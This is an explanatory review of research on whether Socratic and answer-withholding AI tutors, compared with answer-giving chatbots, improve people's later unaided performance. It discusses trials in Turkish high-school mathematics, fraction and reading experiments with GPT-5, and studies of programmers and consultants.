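# Socratic and Scaffolded AI Assistance: Does It Build Lasting Independent Judgment?

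## Two kinds of AI help and how their after-effects are measured

Socratic and scaffolded AI assistants are chatbots and tutoring programs designed to leave part of the thinking to the user. A Socratic assistant mainly asks questions. A guarded tutor gives hints and guidance but is instructed to withhold full solutions. Researchers compared one such tutor with an open chatbot in Turkish high-school mathematics classes. An answer-giving assistant supplies the solution or verdict when the user asks for it. The choice of design matters because so many people now study with chatbots. Contractor and Reyes (2026) report in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that over 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. College-age users send nearly half of the messages, and more than a quarter of those concern learning. Researchers in education, psychology and economics want to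 know how each design affects users after they stop using the assistant, and whether any lasting effect helps them resist someone who is trying to mislead them.

Suppose a man reads that a herbal tea prevents heart disease. The article is based on one study, in which sixty patients with high blood pressure drank the tea for a month and their blood pressure fell. He asks two AI assistants whether the claim is true. The answer-giving assistant replies in seconds that the evidence is too weak to tell. The Socratic assistant asks him who took part in the study and what the researchers measured. He goes back to the article, finds that every participant already had high blood pressure and that nobody counted heart attacks, and reaches the same correct conclusion himself.

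The two assistants can be compared on four outcomes. Assisted performance is how well he judges claims while the AI is available, and the two assistants do equally well on it here. Immediate unaided performance is how well he judges a new claim that same evening with the AI switched off. Delayed unaided performance is his score on such a test days, weeks or months later. Resistance to a persuader is whether his judgment holds when a person or another AI tries to change it. Unlike a printed claim, a tea seller can reply that the patients were "people just like you", change the subject, or press him to decide tonight. A good score on printed claims therefore doesn't show that he would withstand the seller, so researchers have to test that separately.

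In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) calls what the man did with the second assistant a check, meaning a person's own attempt to test whether the evidence supports a claim. An attempt that ends in the wrong answer still counts, but copying a correct verdict from the AI does not. The man therefore got different amounts of practice from the two assistants, even though he reached the same opinion with both. That difference matters only if this kind of practice has a lasting effect.

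### Performance during practice and learning that lasts

Psychologists studied this problem long before chatbots existed. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge measurable during or just after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later retention and use in new situations. The review describes many experiments in which performance did not track learning, including some in which the two moved in opposite directions.

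In one of these, participants learned to find the volumes of four differently shaped solids. One group finished all the practice problems on one shape before starting the next, and the other did the same kinds of problems in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group solved more a week later, plausibly because people who practise one shape at a time never have to work out which formula to use. Badminton players practising three kinds of serve showed the same reversal. Those who practised each serve in a block did better in training, but those who mixed them did better later, even when serving from the other side of the court.

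Learning can also happen without showing in performance. In a 1930 experiment, rats wandered through a maze with no food at the end of it for ten days and hardly improved. When the experimenters introduced food on day 11, the rats' error rate dropped almost at once to that of rats that had received food all along.

Testing people as soon as the help is removed does not entirely solve the problem, because an immediate test can miss differences that appear later. Soderstrom and Bjork describe high-school students who studied French vocabulary either for thirty minutes on one day or for ten minutes on each of three days. The two groups' scores were virtually identical right after the last session, but seven days later the students who had spread out their study recalled more words. Asking learners how much they learned is no substitute for a delayed test, because people tend to read smooth practice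 as a sign of learning and may come to prefer the conditions in which they learn less.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes a person's immediate output with AI, *Y*, such as an essay or a verdict, from their capability without it. *K*₀ and *K*₁ are that capability before and after a period of use, and the quantity of interest is the change, Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀. *Y* can rise whether Δ*K* is positive, zero or negative. Fan also distinguishes the design that researchers assign from the thinking that users do. One person can answer a Socratic assistant's questions with lazy guesses, while another can get a verdict on a study from an answer-giving assistant and then read the study. A trial that randomly assigns people to one assistant or the other therefore measures the effect of the design, but does not directly show that harder thinking caused the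 result.

Research on generative AI has often failed to distinguish these quantities. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, point to a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that set out to estimate ChatGPT's effect on "student learning" but reported its effect on academic performance across 69 studies. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, includes ten studies of learning. In three of them, the AI group could use AI in the final assessment, so those studies measured assisted performance rather than learning.

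### The assistance dilemma

An assistant shouldn't simply help as little as possible, even though easy practice can teach less, because a learner who is stuck gets no useful practice either. The learning scientists Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007, in work on tutoring software that coaches students through problems step by step. In *The Assistance Dilemma And Discovery Learning*, McLaren explains that the question is how a learning environment should balance giving and withholding help so that students learn the most. Help lets a struggling student move forward, but too much of it takes away the part of the task that the student needed to practise.

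Human tutors face the same choice. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) recount a 1975 study in which tutors taught young children to assemble a puzzle. Children learned most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give the child just enough information to take the next step. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, an approach that the original researchers called "disastrous". The successful tutors were providing a scaffold, which is temporary support that lets a learner do a task they could not yet do alone. If the support never ends, and the man with the herbal tea gets the same two questions from his assistant every time, nobody can tell whether he would think of them himself.

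The dilemma has no general answer, and LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* calls it central to the "education wars" between advocates of direct instruction and advocates of discovery. LearnLab, a research centre for the science of learning, expects progress to come from measurement. It says researchers should specify the dimensions along which help can vary, then find the best level for a given goal and state of knowledge. For the tea claim, the question "what did the researchers measure?" is enough help for a reader who knows that lower blood pressure and fewer heart attacks are different results. A reader who doesn't know this will see that blood pressure fell and conclude that the tea works. That reader probably needs an explanation or a worked example first, so a Socratic assistant that asks both readers the same questions gives the second too little help.

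### Boosts, nudges and filters

Public policy has a parallel debate about whether to improve people's decisions or their ability to decide. A filter acts before the person does, for instance by removing the false tea article from a news feed. A nudge leaves the options open but arranges them so that people tend to choose one, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) defines boosts as interventions that target people's competences rather than their immediate behaviour, and adds that their purpose must be transparent so that people can decline them.

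Short-term boosts last only as long as the setting that provides them, while long-term boosts last beyond it. Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, illustrate the difference with a diagnosis. Ten percent of the walk-in patients at a clinic have sepsis. A certain set of symptoms appears in 80 percent of patients with sepsis and 10 percent of those without it. It is hard to see from these percentages how likely a patient with the symptoms is to have sepsis, but counting out 100 patients makes it easy. Ten have sepsis, and eight of these show the symptoms. Ninety do not have sepsis, and nine of these show the symptoms. So 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms, or 47 percent, have sepsis. A health authority that prints these counts gives its readers a short-term boost, which helps only with the problem on that page. A course that teaches people to turn percentages into counts themselves gives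 them a long-term boost. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite a computer tutorial whose trainees had lost none of this skill after 15 weeks.

They also propose a practical test for telling nudges from boosts, which is to remove the intervention and see whether the new behaviour persists. If it does, the intervention was more likely a boost, but if people go back to their old behaviour, it was probably a nudge. They allow for mixed cases, since a nudge that people meet every day may build a habit that continues after the nudge is removed.

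Applied to AI, the test is the same as measuring users' unaided performance after a delay, so nobody can classify an assistant by its conversational style. If users stop asking who took part in a study on the day a Socratic assistant is taken away, it has not given them a long-term boost, however many good questions it asked. Herzog and Hertwig also warn that boosts are unlikely to work unless people have both the ability and the motivation to develop the competence. A man who only wants to know whether to buy the tea may lack the motivation.

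### Transfer, and why suspicion is not discernment

If the man does keep the habit of asking who was studied, the next question is where he can use it. Near transfer is using a learned skill on similar new tasks, such as judging a claim about a vitamin pill that rests on a study of hospital patients. Far transfer is using it in a very different setting. For example, a phone call offering an investment doesn't look like a health article, but a caller who quotes three delighted clients is also presenting evidence from an unrepresentative group.

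Learners need to remember a rule and recognise when a new claim calls for it. Trattner distinguishes this recognition from the ability to apply a rule when told that it applies, using the example of a sports drink tested only on trained athletes. Without a cue, people seldom recognise that a rule applies, so an exam that put "check who took part" before each item would overstate what learners can do on their own.

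A lesson can also change how much people believe without improving their discernment, which is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Researchers often measure discernment by having people rate both kinds of claim, then subtracting the average rating of the false claims from the average rating of the true ones. The invented ratings below run from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true).

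| | True claims | False claims | Discernment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before any lesson | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| After a lesson that breeds general suspicion | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| After a lesson that improves discernment | 72 | 30 | 42 |

Belief in false claims falls by 20 points after either lesson. If a study showed participants only false claims, the lessons would look equally good, even though the suspicious group has become worse at telling true claims from false ones. The suspicion does more harm when most of what people read is true. If nine claims in ten are true, the suspicious group's belief falls by 25 points on each of the nine true claims and by 20 points on the false one.

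Under Trattner's measure, good judgment means accepting a claim, rejecting it or withholding judgment, as the evidence warrants. For the tea claim, the right response is to withhold judgment. A fair test of resistance to persuasion also has to include some persuaders who are right, because someone who refuses every caller will resist every fraudster but will also hang up on a bank employee with a genuine warning.

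### Reading an effect in standard deviations

Studies use different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. According to the research organisation MDRC, the effect size is usually the treated group's average minus the control group's, divided by the pooled SD of the two groups. Contractor and Reyes divide by the SD of the control group alone, which usually makes little difference. If a group that practised with AI averages 65 percent on a test, a group that practised without it averages 60, and the SD is 20 points, the effect is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the AI group would then outscore about 60 percent of the other group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

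The spread of scores can differ between tests, which affects comparisons over time. A gap of 8 points on a test with an SD of 25 is 0.32 SD. If the gap is 4 points a month later on a test with an SD of 16, it has halved in points but fallen only to 0.25 SD. Checking both figures helps avoid mistaking a change in spread for lasting learning.

For decades, researchers followed the statistician Jacob Cohen in calling an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argues that these labels mislead in education, where effects that are small by Cohen's standards are larger than those of most programmes tested. Across 1,942 effect sizes from 747 randomised trials with standardised tests, the median was 0.10 SD. On Kraft's replacement scale, as summarised by the Center for Global Development, a think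 tank, effects below 0.05 SD are small and those above 0.20 SD are large.

The ChatGPT meta-analysis that Yan and colleagues criticise found an average effect of 0.7 SD, seven times Kraft's median. The comparison is rough, because short quizzes written to match a lesson tend to produce bigger effects than standardised tests do. Yan and colleagues argue that the figure probably reflects immediate success on the task, and that still seems more likely than a sevenfold improvement in teaching.

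Realistic effects are also hard to detect. Kraft complains that outsized benchmarks lead researchers to run studies too small to find them. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the expected effect in standard deviations, which is 25 people for an effect of 0.8 SD and 1,600 for 0.10 SD. Fan cites a review of 56 studies of AI and learning in which only 21 percent met minimum requirements for statistical power, so "no significant difference" in these studies often means that the study lacked the power to detect one.

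An effect size also depends on what the comparison group did. For example, students might score 30 percent before practising with AI and 55 percent afterwards, unaided, while a group that studied for the same time without AI goes from 30 to 60. The AI group's gain is then not evidence that AI helped, because the other group gained more. A week later both groups might have slipped to 50, in which case the AI group's decline can't simply be attributed to AI. The tea study had no untreated patients for comparison, so nobody knows whether the treated patients' blood pressure would have fallen anyway.

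Studies differ in what they mean by "without AI." Contractor and Reyes point out that some compare an AI tutor with an active alternative, such as note-taking or human tutoring, and others with whatever students would normally do. An AI tutor that only equals a good human tutor may still be well worth having. Contractor and Reyes also separate studies that fix the study time from those that let students stop when they like, because in the latter AI can change both how long students work and how much they learn per minute. The average effect of offering an assistant also depends on how many students use it. If the offer raises the average score by 5 points and only half the students use the assistant, the users gained about 10 points on average, provided the offer did nothing for the rest.

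## The school mathematics trial that compared an open chatbot with a guarded tutor

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey. Students practised mathematics with an open chatbot, a guarded tutor, or only their textbook and notes. In the same lesson, they all then took an exam on the same topics without help. Compared with students who had only their textbook and notes, those who used the open chatbot scored higher in practice but lower on the exam. Those who used the guarded tutor had a much larger gain in practice and scored about the same on the exam.

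### The classes and the problems

The trial ran in the autumn of 2023 in about fifty classes in grades 9, 10 and 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics curriculum, including logic, probability, functions and the equations of lines. In each session the teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied and solved examples on the board. The students then worked through a set of practice problems and took a closed-book exam with their laptops shut. Both the practice work and the exam counted towards their grades.

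Teachers wrote each exam problem to resemble one of the practice problems. In one grade 10 session, a practice problem asked how many ways 12 people can form three teams of four (the answer is 5,775). The matching exam problem asked how many ways 15 people can form three teams of five, called team A, team B and team C. The two solutions differ in one step. The practice teams have no names, so the student has to divide by 6, the number of ways to order three teams. The exam teams are named, so dividing by 6 would be a mistake. A student who understood this step could solve both problems, but having copied "5,775" from a screen would be little help on the exam. The exam tested near transfer, and students took it right after practice.

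The school places students in classes at random, except for its honours classes, which the researchers left out of the main analysis. The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups for all four sessions. The main sample had 839 students: 320 in the control group, 242 with the open chatbot (GPT Base) and 277 with the guarded tutor (GPT Tutor). Students in the control group had no devices. Those in the other two groups had their books and notes, as well as a laptop that opened directly onto the chatbot, and a teacher and a staff member made sure nobody opened anything else. Independent graders marked the papers.

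In five class sessions the AI practice didn't take place, for instance because the laptops arrived late or the teacher didn't realise it was a chatbot session. The main analysis keeps those classes in their assigned groups, and leaving them out changes the results very little.

### How GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and had the same chat window. They differed in their prompts, the hidden instructions that the model receives before the student types anything. The team's earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes both prompts for one problem, finding the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0.

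The GPT Base prompt is only a few lines long. It includes the problem and instructs GPT-4 to tutor the student through the solution and to follow the student's requests carefully. GPT Base was therefore nominally a tutor too, but when a student typed "what is the answer", it usually gave the answer.

The GPT Tutor prompt starts with general rules. GPT-4 should ask students to show their work and say where they are stuck, and give no help until they do. It should reveal as little as possible at first and more if the student keeps struggling. It may include the next step in a hint, but it must never give the full solution. If a student proposes an answer, GPT-4 should say whether it is right. If the student reached the right answer without guidance, GPT-4 should ask them to explain how they got it.

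Notes on the specific problem come after these rules and are based on material from teachers. For the line problem, the notes contain the correct solution, 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0, the four steps that lead to it, and a suggested opening question about the slopes of parallel lines. They also include a likely mistake, reading the slope of the original line as 2 instead of 2/3, and guidance on how to respond to it.

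GPT Tutor withheld solutions, but it also had correct solutions to work from and advice on where students go wrong. The trial tested these features together. No class used a chatbot that had the teachers' notes but gave full solutions on request, so the trial can't show how much of the difference between the two chatbots came from withholding answers. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes a study to isolate the effect of withholding. It would compare no tutor, a guarded tutor and a tutor with an explain mode that the instructor can switch on, and test students without the tool two weeks later.

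### Practice scores and exam scores

The table gives average scores as a percentage of the available points. The control figures are plain averages. Each chatbot figure is the control average plus the chatbot's estimated effect, adjusted for students' previous grades, teacher, grader and similar differences.

| | Control | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Practice, with books or AI | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
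| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

News reports usually give these results as percentages of the control group's score. GPT Base raised practice scores by 13.7 points, or 48 percent of the control group's 28.4, and GPT Tutor raised them by 36.1 points, or 127 percent. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 5.4 points lower than the control group, a drop of 17 percent. The GPT Tutor group scored 0.4 points lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. The problems were hard, since the control group earned less than a third of the points.

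Individual exam scores in the control group had a standard deviation of 27.7 points, so the loss from GPT Base is about 0.19 SD. That loss is nearly twice the size of Kraft's median gain for education programmes. The comparison is rough, since the exam closely matched the practice problems.

The 17 percent figure also depends on the adjustments. Before the trial, the researchers registered a simpler analysis that compares the groups' averages directly. By that method, the GPT Base group scored 3.5 points lower, or about 11 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.7 points. Other versions of the adjusted analysis give losses between 4.1 and 6.9 points. The evidence that GPT Base did harm is therefore fairly solid, but the size of the harm is less certain.

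The registered comparison for GPT Tutor gives an interval from 3.0 points below the control group to 1.8 points above it. A gain equal to Kraft's median of 0.10 SD would be about 2.8 points on this exam, which is above that interval, so the trial was large enough to show that even an ordinary gain is unlikely. GPT Tutor avoided the harm that GPT Base caused, but its students learned no more than students who practised from a textbook. The GPT Tutor group scored 2.8 points higher on the exam than the GPT Base group, which a trial without the control group could have reported as a learning gain.

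The practice scores also gave the false impression that weaker students were catching up. Both chatbots narrowed the spread of scores during practice. GPT Base raised the scores of students with below-median grades by about 18 points and those of stronger students by about 10. On the exam, however, the spread was about the same in all three groups.

### Wrong answers and copied answers

GPT Base could have harmed students by teaching them mistakes, or by letting them copy answers instead of practising. To check for mistakes, Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51 percent of the time, used a wrong method 42 percent of the time, and used a correct method but made an arithmetic error 8 percent of the time.

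If the chatbot's wrong methods had misled students, the GPT Base group should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot usually got wrong. The researchers found no reliable sign of this, although the same errors clearly lowered practice scores. Arithmetic slips hurt practice scores about as much as wrong methods did, even though high-school students should find slips easier to catch. This suggests that many were copying without reading. The researchers conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" and that this was the main cause of the harm.

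That conclusion is plausible, but the estimates behind it are imprecise. For problems that GPT Base always answered correctly, the estimated exam loss is 3.5 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 5.4 points overall. If these estimates are right, about two-thirds of the harm would remain with a chatbot that never made mistakes. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, suggested that the chatbot's errors may also have contributed, and the data don't rule that out.

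The same analysis found that GPT Base raised practice scores by about 36 points on problems it always got right, as much as GPT Tutor did. So GPT Tutor's large lead in practice seems to have come mostly from having the correct solution in its prompt, and is little evidence of how well it taught. Models released since GPT-4 make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. An open chatbot built on one of them would probably produce practice scores as good as GPT Tutor's, and teachers would be even less likely to notice from the practice work that students weren't learning.

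The researchers studied how students used the two tools by sorting each student's first chat message about each problem into types. The table gives each type's share of first messages. A dash means the type was not among the three most common in that session.

| First message | GPT Base, session 1 | GPT Base, session 4 | GPT Tutor, session 1 | GPT Tutor, session 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pastes the question | 38% | 26% | 31% | 13% |
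| Asks for the answer | 29% | 36% | 6% | – |
| Asks for help | 8% | 9% | – | 22% |
| Proposes an answer | – | – | 27% | 24% |

Over the four sessions, students with GPT Base kept asking for answers, while students with GPT Tutor increasingly asked for help or offered an answer of their own. The GPT Tutor group also sent more messages per problem and spent about two minutes longer per session with the chatbot than the GPT Base group, which averaged 15.5 minutes. This looks like more thinking, but we can't be sure from the logs, because a message such as "the answer is 456" may follow ten minutes of work or none. Because GPT Tutor's replies showed whether a proposed answer was right, students could also guess until they found the right one.

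The practice work counted towards students' grades, which gave them a good reason to copy. Homework often creates the same incentive. An open chatbot might do less harm to people who practise only because they want to learn, but the trial had no such group.

### What the students thought they had learned

In a short survey after each exam, students who had used GPT Base rated their learning and exam performance about as highly as the control group did, although they had scored lower. Students who had used GPT Tutor found the practice session more useful than the control group did and rated their exam performance more highly, but they hadn't scored higher.

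The survey also asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up for the AI's help. The GPT Base group offered about two minutes more than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group nearly four minutes more. A school that chose by student preference would have picked GPT Tutor over the textbook and seen no improvement in exam scores. Soderstrom and Bjork's review describes people who learned without AI similarly overestimating how much a study method helped them.

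### Why the guarded tutor didn't raise exam scores

Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, had expected GPT Tutor to beat the control group, according to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used A GPT-4 AI Tutor. They did Worse*. It didn't, and the trial was not designed to explain why. The explanations offered since are partly guesswork.

One possible explanation is that students lost interest. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), who also include Sungu, call the reason unclear and suggest that students may have disengaged once they realised the tutor would not give them the answers. The chat logs don't fit this explanation well, since the average student wrote more messages to GPT Tutor than to GPT Base and stayed longer. However, averages can hide a group that gave up early, and a student can spend a long time in a chat without thinking hard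 about the problem.

Hamsa Bastani, another of the researchers, explains the earlier work differently in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*. She says that students ask for help too early and undermine their own "productive struggle", the time they spend working on a hard problem themselves. GPT Tutor asked students to show some work first, but a student could write one line and then collect hints for the rest. The scores are consistent with this. Students earned 64.5 percent of the points with the tutor's hints and 31.7 percent without them on similar problems soon afterwards, so they evidently needed the hints for many steps they couldn't yet do alone. In terms of the assistance dilemma, a tutor can help too much even if it never gives the full solution.

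A chatbot that only responds to questions also depends on students knowing what to ask. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. It reports a later trial, by a team that includes both Bastanis, in which an algorithm chose practice problems to suit each student.

The control group had decent practice, which may also matter. Its students had just watched a teacher solve examples, and they worked on the same problems with a textbook and notes. They got most of the practice problems wrong, but they had to attempt every step themselves. Students who had no practice period would have been an easier comparison for GPT Tutor.

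The trial took place in one school and one subject, when chatbots were still new to students. Sungu told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that GPT Tutor was "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". The published prompt supports this description. For the problem about parallel lines, the instructions to GPT-4 describe the student as learning about conditional propositions, which looks like a leftover from a logic lesson.

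Nobody tested the students on the same material days or weeks later. The harm from GPT Base may later have faded or grown, and GPT Tutor could have had a benefit that appeared only after a delay, as spaced study did for the students of French vocabulary. Later trials have used stronger models, more elaborate guarded tutors and delayed tests, and in some of them students with open access to AI learned at least as much as the others.

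## How receiving answers weakens later unaided work

Students in the Turkish trial who copied answers from GPT Base could have done worse on the exam for several reasons. Most obviously, they missed practice. Copying may also make people expect problems to take less effort, so they give up sooner when working alone, and it may give them a false idea of what they can do. The remedy depends on the cause. Someone who never learned to divide fractions has to learn it, but someone who has only got used to instant answers might recover after a few minutes of ordinary work.

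### Fraction problems with GPT-5 and then without it

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured both skill and willingness to keep trying. They ran three experiments with 1,222 US adults recruited through the online research platform Prolific. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, some short, such as 3/5 + 1/4, and some longer, such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. The control group had no help. The AI group could chat with OpenAI's GPT-5 during the first 12 problems. GPT-5 had been given each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After the 12th problem, the chat window disappeared without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems alone.

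Participants' pay didn't depend on their scores, wrong answers carried no penalty, and anyone could press a "skip" button. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. One of the three exactly repeated a practice problem.

These figures probably exaggerate the harm. To limit the study to people who could do basic fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 control participants but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the study compared nearly the whole AI group with roughly the stronger three-quarters of the control group. In the extreme case that all 49 excluded people would have solved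 nothing at the end, including them would bring both groups to about 55 percent.

Liu and colleagues pointed out this problem and fixed it in a second experiment with 667 new participants. Everyone started with three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers used those problems to decide whom to exclude. This time they excluded about 12 percent of the AI group and 13 percent of the control group. They also gave the control group a side panel with worked solutions to the three easy problems and removed it before the test, so that both groups had something taken away.

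After these repairs, the AI group solved 71 percent of the test problems and the control group 77 percent. The gap was still statistically significant, but at 0.20 SD it was less than half the 0.45 SD gap in the first experiment. The AI group skipped 10 percent of the problems and the control group 7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the AI group solved 78 percent of the test problems and the control group 85 percent, about the same gap as in the full sample.

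One remaining flaw was that the instructions encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, but encouraged the AI group to use the AI. Some control participants may have done better on the test simply because they were already using pen and paper.

The third experiment used reading questions instead of fractions. Each question presented two short texts and asked how one writer would respond to the other. In one question, an analyst predicts longer queues in the first year after a library drops its late fees, while other researchers find that such delays pass after two or three years. The correct answer is that the researchers would urge the analyst to check whether the delays last. After five practice questions, participants answered three test questions without help. The AI group got 76 percent right and the control group 89 percent, a difference of 0.42 standard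 deviations. The AI group skipped 8 percent of the test questions, compared with 1 percent in the control group.

Of the three experiments, this one used the task most like judging whether evidence supports a claim. But it was small, with 168 people after exclusions. The control group's side panel also contained reading tips that the AI group never saw, such as to check for answers that are right except for one detail. Those tips may explain some of the gap between the groups.

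### Problems people skipped and problems they got wrong

Each experiment counted skipped problems as unsolved, so its gap can be divided into problems people skipped and problems they tried and got wrong.

| | Total gap in problems solved | From extra skipping | From extra wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First fraction experiment | 17 points | 9 | 8 |
| Second fraction experiment | 6 points | 3 | 3 |
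| Reading experiment | 13 points | 7 | 6 |

About half of each gap came from people who didn't try. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation independent of ability, since a wrong guess carried no penalty, but that seems too strong. Someone who can't remember how to divide fractions has more reason to skip than someone who can, so missed practice would raise the skip rate too. Annoyance might also raise it, because losing an assistant that can answer every question is worse than losing a panel of tips.

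The researchers suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take. Ordinary work then feels slow, which makes asking for another answer more tempting. If that is what happened, people should readjust after some time without the AI, whereas a lack of skill would persist. Three test problems are too few to show which explanation is right, and the researchers didn't ask participants how much effort they expected to need.

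### Practice that never took place

A trial with programmers shows the missing practice more clearly. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but were new to Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and explaining concepts.

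The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the control group averaged 67 percent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not significant. The loss on the quiz was 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control group's score, though summaries of the trial usually give it as "17%". The 17 percent loss in the Turkish trial was a relative drop, so the matching figures are a coincidence. The programmers' loss was 0.74 standard deviations (SD), but with 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD.

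The gap was widest on the debugging questions. In its summary of the trial, Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says this is likely because developers without AI ran into more errors, including errors in the Trio concepts on the quiz, and had to fix them on their own. This is a hypothesis, because the trial didn't vary how many errors people met. It agrees with the older learning research that Trattner reviews, in which working out an answer teaches more than receiving it, and even failed attempts teach something if the right answer follows. The control group in the fraction experiments got this kind of practice, since participants saw the correct solution immediately after getting a problem wrong. Those who copied from GPT-5 had no mistake to learn from.

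Working without AI isn't always good practice, though. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group data-science tasks outside their usual work. Half received training in ChatGPT and used it with GPT-4, and the others received training in Google, the programming forum Stack Overflow and similar resources. Of the nearly one thousand consultants assigned to the two groups, 487 finished both of their 90-minute tasks.

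People using ChatGPT outscored a control group by 49 percentage points on a coding task, 20 on a statistics task and 18 on a prediction task. On the coding task, they scored 14 points below the firm's data scientists. But they did no better than the control group on technical questions they answered afterwards without ChatGPT.

Unlike the programmers, the consultants who used AI learned neither more nor less than their control group. The control group may have learned little because the coding task was far too hard for it, which is the risk of too little help in the assistance dilemma. The consultants also couldn't simply copy ChatGPT's answers, because the researchers had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT alone would get them wrong and people had to contribute at several steps. Taking an active part was evidently not enough to teach them what the questions tested.

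A search engine also helps, but students usually still have to find the relevant pieces and put them together. The 2026 working paper *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* by Andy Tao Li, De Liu and Teng Ye compared search engines with ChatGPT in a trial of 583 students in 12 analytics courses at Chinese universities. According to *The Answer Machine*, a review of the paper, students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.1 points higher in practice than students with a search engine, but 4.2 points lower on a paper exam without any tools.

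Another group used the same model with about 200 words of extra instructions to help students break the problem down, give them background knowledge and never reveal the final answer. This group scored 9.2 points higher on the exam than the search-engine group. The guided version did much better against its control group than GPT Tutor did in Turkey, but students who already knew more of the course material gained more from it.

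Each extra minute of practice with the guided version of ChatGPT was associated with 4.3 more points on the exam. Students chose how long to practise, so diligence may explain some of this association, but those who practised longer with standard ChatGPT did no better on the exam.

The disadvantage of a chatbot compared with a search engine may be limited to tasks with an answer to copy. *Search or Chat?* (2026) examined how 194 people learned about debated topics, which have no single correct answer. It reports no significant difference between chatbot and search-engine users in their critical reasoning or in how far they expanded their arguments.

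### Misjudging one's own skill

Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who always have help never find out what they can do alone, and so give up on problems they could have solved. The Turkish students who had used GPT Base made the opposite mistake and overestimated how well they had done, which may lead people to stop studying too soon. Both mistakes could result from too little experience of working alone. The experiments with fractions and reading can't show whether either mistake occurred, because nobody asked participants to predict their scores. Researchers could easily ask people before each unaided problem how likely they are to solve it, then compare the predictions with the results.

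Wiles and colleagues asked the consultants, before and after the tasks, how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems correctly. Afterwards, those who had used ChatGPT made worse forecasts than the control group and were overconfident about what it could do, although the researchers had expected experience with the tool to improve their forecasts. Someone who wrongly expects the AI to handle a problem has little reason to learn how to solve it or to examine the AI's answer.

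### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second fraction experiment, the researchers asked the AI group how they had mainly used GPT-5. The last column shows the change in each group's share of solved problems from the easy problems at the start to the test.

| Main use of GPT-5 | Share of AI group | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped | Change since the start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
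| Getting answers | 61% | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Did not use it | 12% | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group, for comparison | – | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People who took answers did worst, and those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. Participants chose how to use GPT-5, so these differences may reflect the kinds of people who made each choice rather than the effects of answers and hints. Those who ignored GPT-5 practised without AI, just as the control group did, yet they solved 89 percent of the test problems, compared with the control group's 77 percent. The most likely reason is that people who turn down answers are more able or more determined than average.

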